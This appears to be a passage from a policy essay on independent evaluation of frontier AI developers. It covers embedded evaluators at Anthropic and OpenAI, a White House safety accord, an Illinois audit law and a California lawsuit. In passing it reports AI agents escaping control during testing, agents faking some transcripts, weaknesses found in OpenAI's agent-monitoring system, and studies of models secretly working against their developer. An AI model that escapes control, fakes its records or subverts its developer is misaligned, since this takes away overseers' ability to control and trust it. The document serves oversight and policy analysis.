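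According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own report on the incident ran to 37 pages and METR's outside analysis to 91. METR did not check OpenAI's report, because it didn't see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. Still, the outside review took only four weeks from agreement to publication, while the Illinois audit duty won't produce any report before 2028.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

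On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised them "employee-like access" too. Embedded evaluators, as they are called, can watch staff train a model, follow the decisions about its release and ask employees questions, instead of testing the finished model for a few days.

Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled funding or government.

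Accenture was an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it already had a large business built on Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its Claude models. On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture would not meet that condition. Faculty's engineers may do excellent work, but the public has less reason to trust their favourable reports.

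AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

METR's team had started work at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, with access to most of what Anthropic's risk teams see, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

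OpenAI took two months to sign its agreements. On 16 November it announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see material such as unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on the task.

The table shows how far each arrangement had got by early December 2026.

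| Reviewer | Company | Task | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Pilot review of the system that monitors AI agents | Finished in August, summary published in October |
| METR | Anthropic | Assessment of the company's risks and practices | Began by mid-October; METR has published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Under way by mid-October, after a published pilot |
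| Faculty | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Announced in September, findings unconfirmed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Signed in November, two reports promised |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Signed in November, report to come |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Signed in November, report to come |
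| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Signed in November; mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish findings |

This is a lot of activity for three months, but OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

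thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that people should welcome the programme and also acknowledge that it does not keep Altman's promise. That seems right. Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will test some important claims, including whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developer and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. But few employees need permission to talk to a colleague.

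### The White House accord

OpenAI says that its new assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed this one-page document on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the National Law Review, each company made four commitments:

1. It will set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. The controls should cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
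2. It will have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. It will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board oversee the reports of both groups and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is sensible, and companies use something similar for their accounts. The third commitment goes further than an Illinois compliance audit in one respect, because the outsider would assess whether controls work as well as whether the company did what it promised.

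However, the accord sets no minimum for any of this. It doesn't define who counts as independent, what qualifications an auditor needs, how and how often to test the controls, or what to report, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The board committee has to ensure that problems get fixed, but nobody has specified what it must do if managers disagree with the auditor. Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might have METR work in its offices for a year, while another might pay a consultant to spend a week reading policies.

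The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps. But the accord is awkward to cite as proof that no law is needed, because a sentence near the end reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### Who is left out

Six companies signed the accord, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which may also be large enough to require an audit under the Illinois law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight, according to AFP. Of the signatories, only Anthropic and OpenAI are confirmed to have evaluators working inside the company.

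Even a few absences can seriously weaken voluntary review, because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. Suppose two of eight developers routinely break their own safety promises. Outside reviews of five developers chosen at random would cover at least one of those two about nine times in ten. If the five are volunteers and the two offenders stay out, the reviews will cover neither, however good they are.

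New companies may also stay out of the accord. Cato acknowledges that other companies may replace today's major developers, and asks what would happen if one of them ignored the accord. A court might eventually treat the accord as standard industry practice and hold every developer to it, but Cato expects that to take time.

Small developers have the opposite complaint, that large developers are writing the rules they will have to follow. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy after the White House discussed frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies that August. A legislature can also ignore small companies, but it has to publish its bill before passing it.

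### When a company dislikes a finding

A company that controls a review can exclude a question from it, so it seldom needs to suppress a finding. Outsiders cannot tell from METR's August report whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, because METR had agreed not to examine that question.

The company can also influence what the reviewer writes without making a threat. METR admitted in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls when it drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. It felt this pressure even though it had taken no payment. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for the admission.

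Terms can also differ between two reviews at the same company in the same summer. In the August report, METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions. In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report on several new weaknesses, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

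Newer agreements are better because METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions limit its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's account of a rushed safety test, Apollo's report might say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Employees may also hesitate to talk, because OpenAI dismissed staff who said they were fired for their contact with evaluators.

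Public pressure seems to have improved some of these terms. NDTV, drawing on Reuters, reports that both companies at first wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open in the negotiations shortly before it announced its agreement with METR. This supports the claim that voluntary terms adapt quickly. But the terms improved while the Hugging Face attack was in the news, and companies could restrict reviewers again just as quickly once people lose interest.

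The Illinois statute would solve only part of this problem. It specifies what the audit must cover instead of leaving that to the developer, and it requires the developer to publish a summary even if the result is embarrassing. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year.

### Taking back a promise

Anthropic has twice provided evidence that a voluntary safety promise may not last, although it has also been more open to outsiders than most developers. In 2023 it sorted models into safety levels and promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not publicly defined the fourth.

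Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It later added that it did have thresholds for the fourth level. Those thresholds were less detailed than the original promise, which had included early-warning tests. Anthropic had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document that few people would read, not in the main list of revisions.

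The second case was more serious. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the same policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic did this because of competition. The company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it.

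That reason is respectable and may be correct, but it also supports passing a law. If a company can't keep a safety promise while its rivals make none, the obvious remedy is to bind the rivals too. In an essay seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together.

However, the Illinois Act would not have stopped Anthropic from removing the pledge. A developer can still rewrite its safety framework if it publishes and justifies the change, and the auditor would then use the new version. The Act does not let a developer cancel the audit, but the accord allows that too, with no automatic legal penalty.

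### Could the FTC enforce a promise?

Cato answers that public promises have legal consequences. The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised yearly outside audits and secretly stopped them, the FTC would have a plausible case.

Facebook's privacy assessments show how slow this route can be. The FTC can't usually fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, and seeks a penalty if the company breaks it. In Facebook's case, seven years passed between the order and the penalty. A developer that broke a promise under the accord for the first time might therefore get little more than an order to improve its conduct.

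The accord's wording would make an FTC case harder, because the agency would have to show that a company misled people about its "robust" controls, and nobody has defined "robust". A company that openly withdraws from the accord is not deceiving anyone about what it will do next, so FTC enforcement is a better remedy for secret breaches than for open withdrawals. Cato itself worries that nobody knows what sanctions the government could impose or whether a good audit would protect a company, which leaves officials free to punish whichever companies they like.

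On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its safety promises under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls with constant oversight. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

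No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation he can prove. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would total $1 million, the most Illinois can seek for a first violation of its Act. If Bonta wins, developers will have good reason to keep their promises or make fewer of them, and making fewer would be cheaper.

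### What a mandate adds, and what it could damage

An audit law requires every large developer to answer some of the same questions each year, including developers that have had no scandal or would rather not know the answers. It would also fill some of the gaps in METR's August investigation, which studied how the agents behaved but did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company had followed its own rules on responding to incidents and using models internally. However, the auditor would be unlikely to read 1,300 transcripts or discover that agents had faked some of them.

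The two kinds of review therefore complement each other, and legislators should worry if mandatory audits might displace voluntary review. Companies could decide that the statutory audit is enough and stop inviting researchers to investigate harder questions. Their lawyers might also discourage such research. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand unredacted transcripts and return twice for more data. A lawyer who thought the findings could prove a violation of the Illinois Act would probably have advised against letting them return.

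This danger exists even without an audit mandate. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that figure now appears in his complaint. A company that wants to keep its problems from prosecutors already has reasons to say little.

Aviation offers a way to protect candour without giving up compulsory oversight. American investigators examine serious air accidents whether or not the airline agrees. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

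Illinois could do something similar on a small scale. The attorney general could announce that he will seek a lower penalty from a developer that quickly lets independent investigators examine a serious incident and publish what they find. He shouldn't offer full immunity, because a company could then avoid every penalty by inviting METR in after each incident.

According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies keep a systematic log of incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers. Legislators could require the log and let the researchers choose how to investigate. The yearly auditor would then check that the log was complete and report how many incidents the company had never let an outsider examine.
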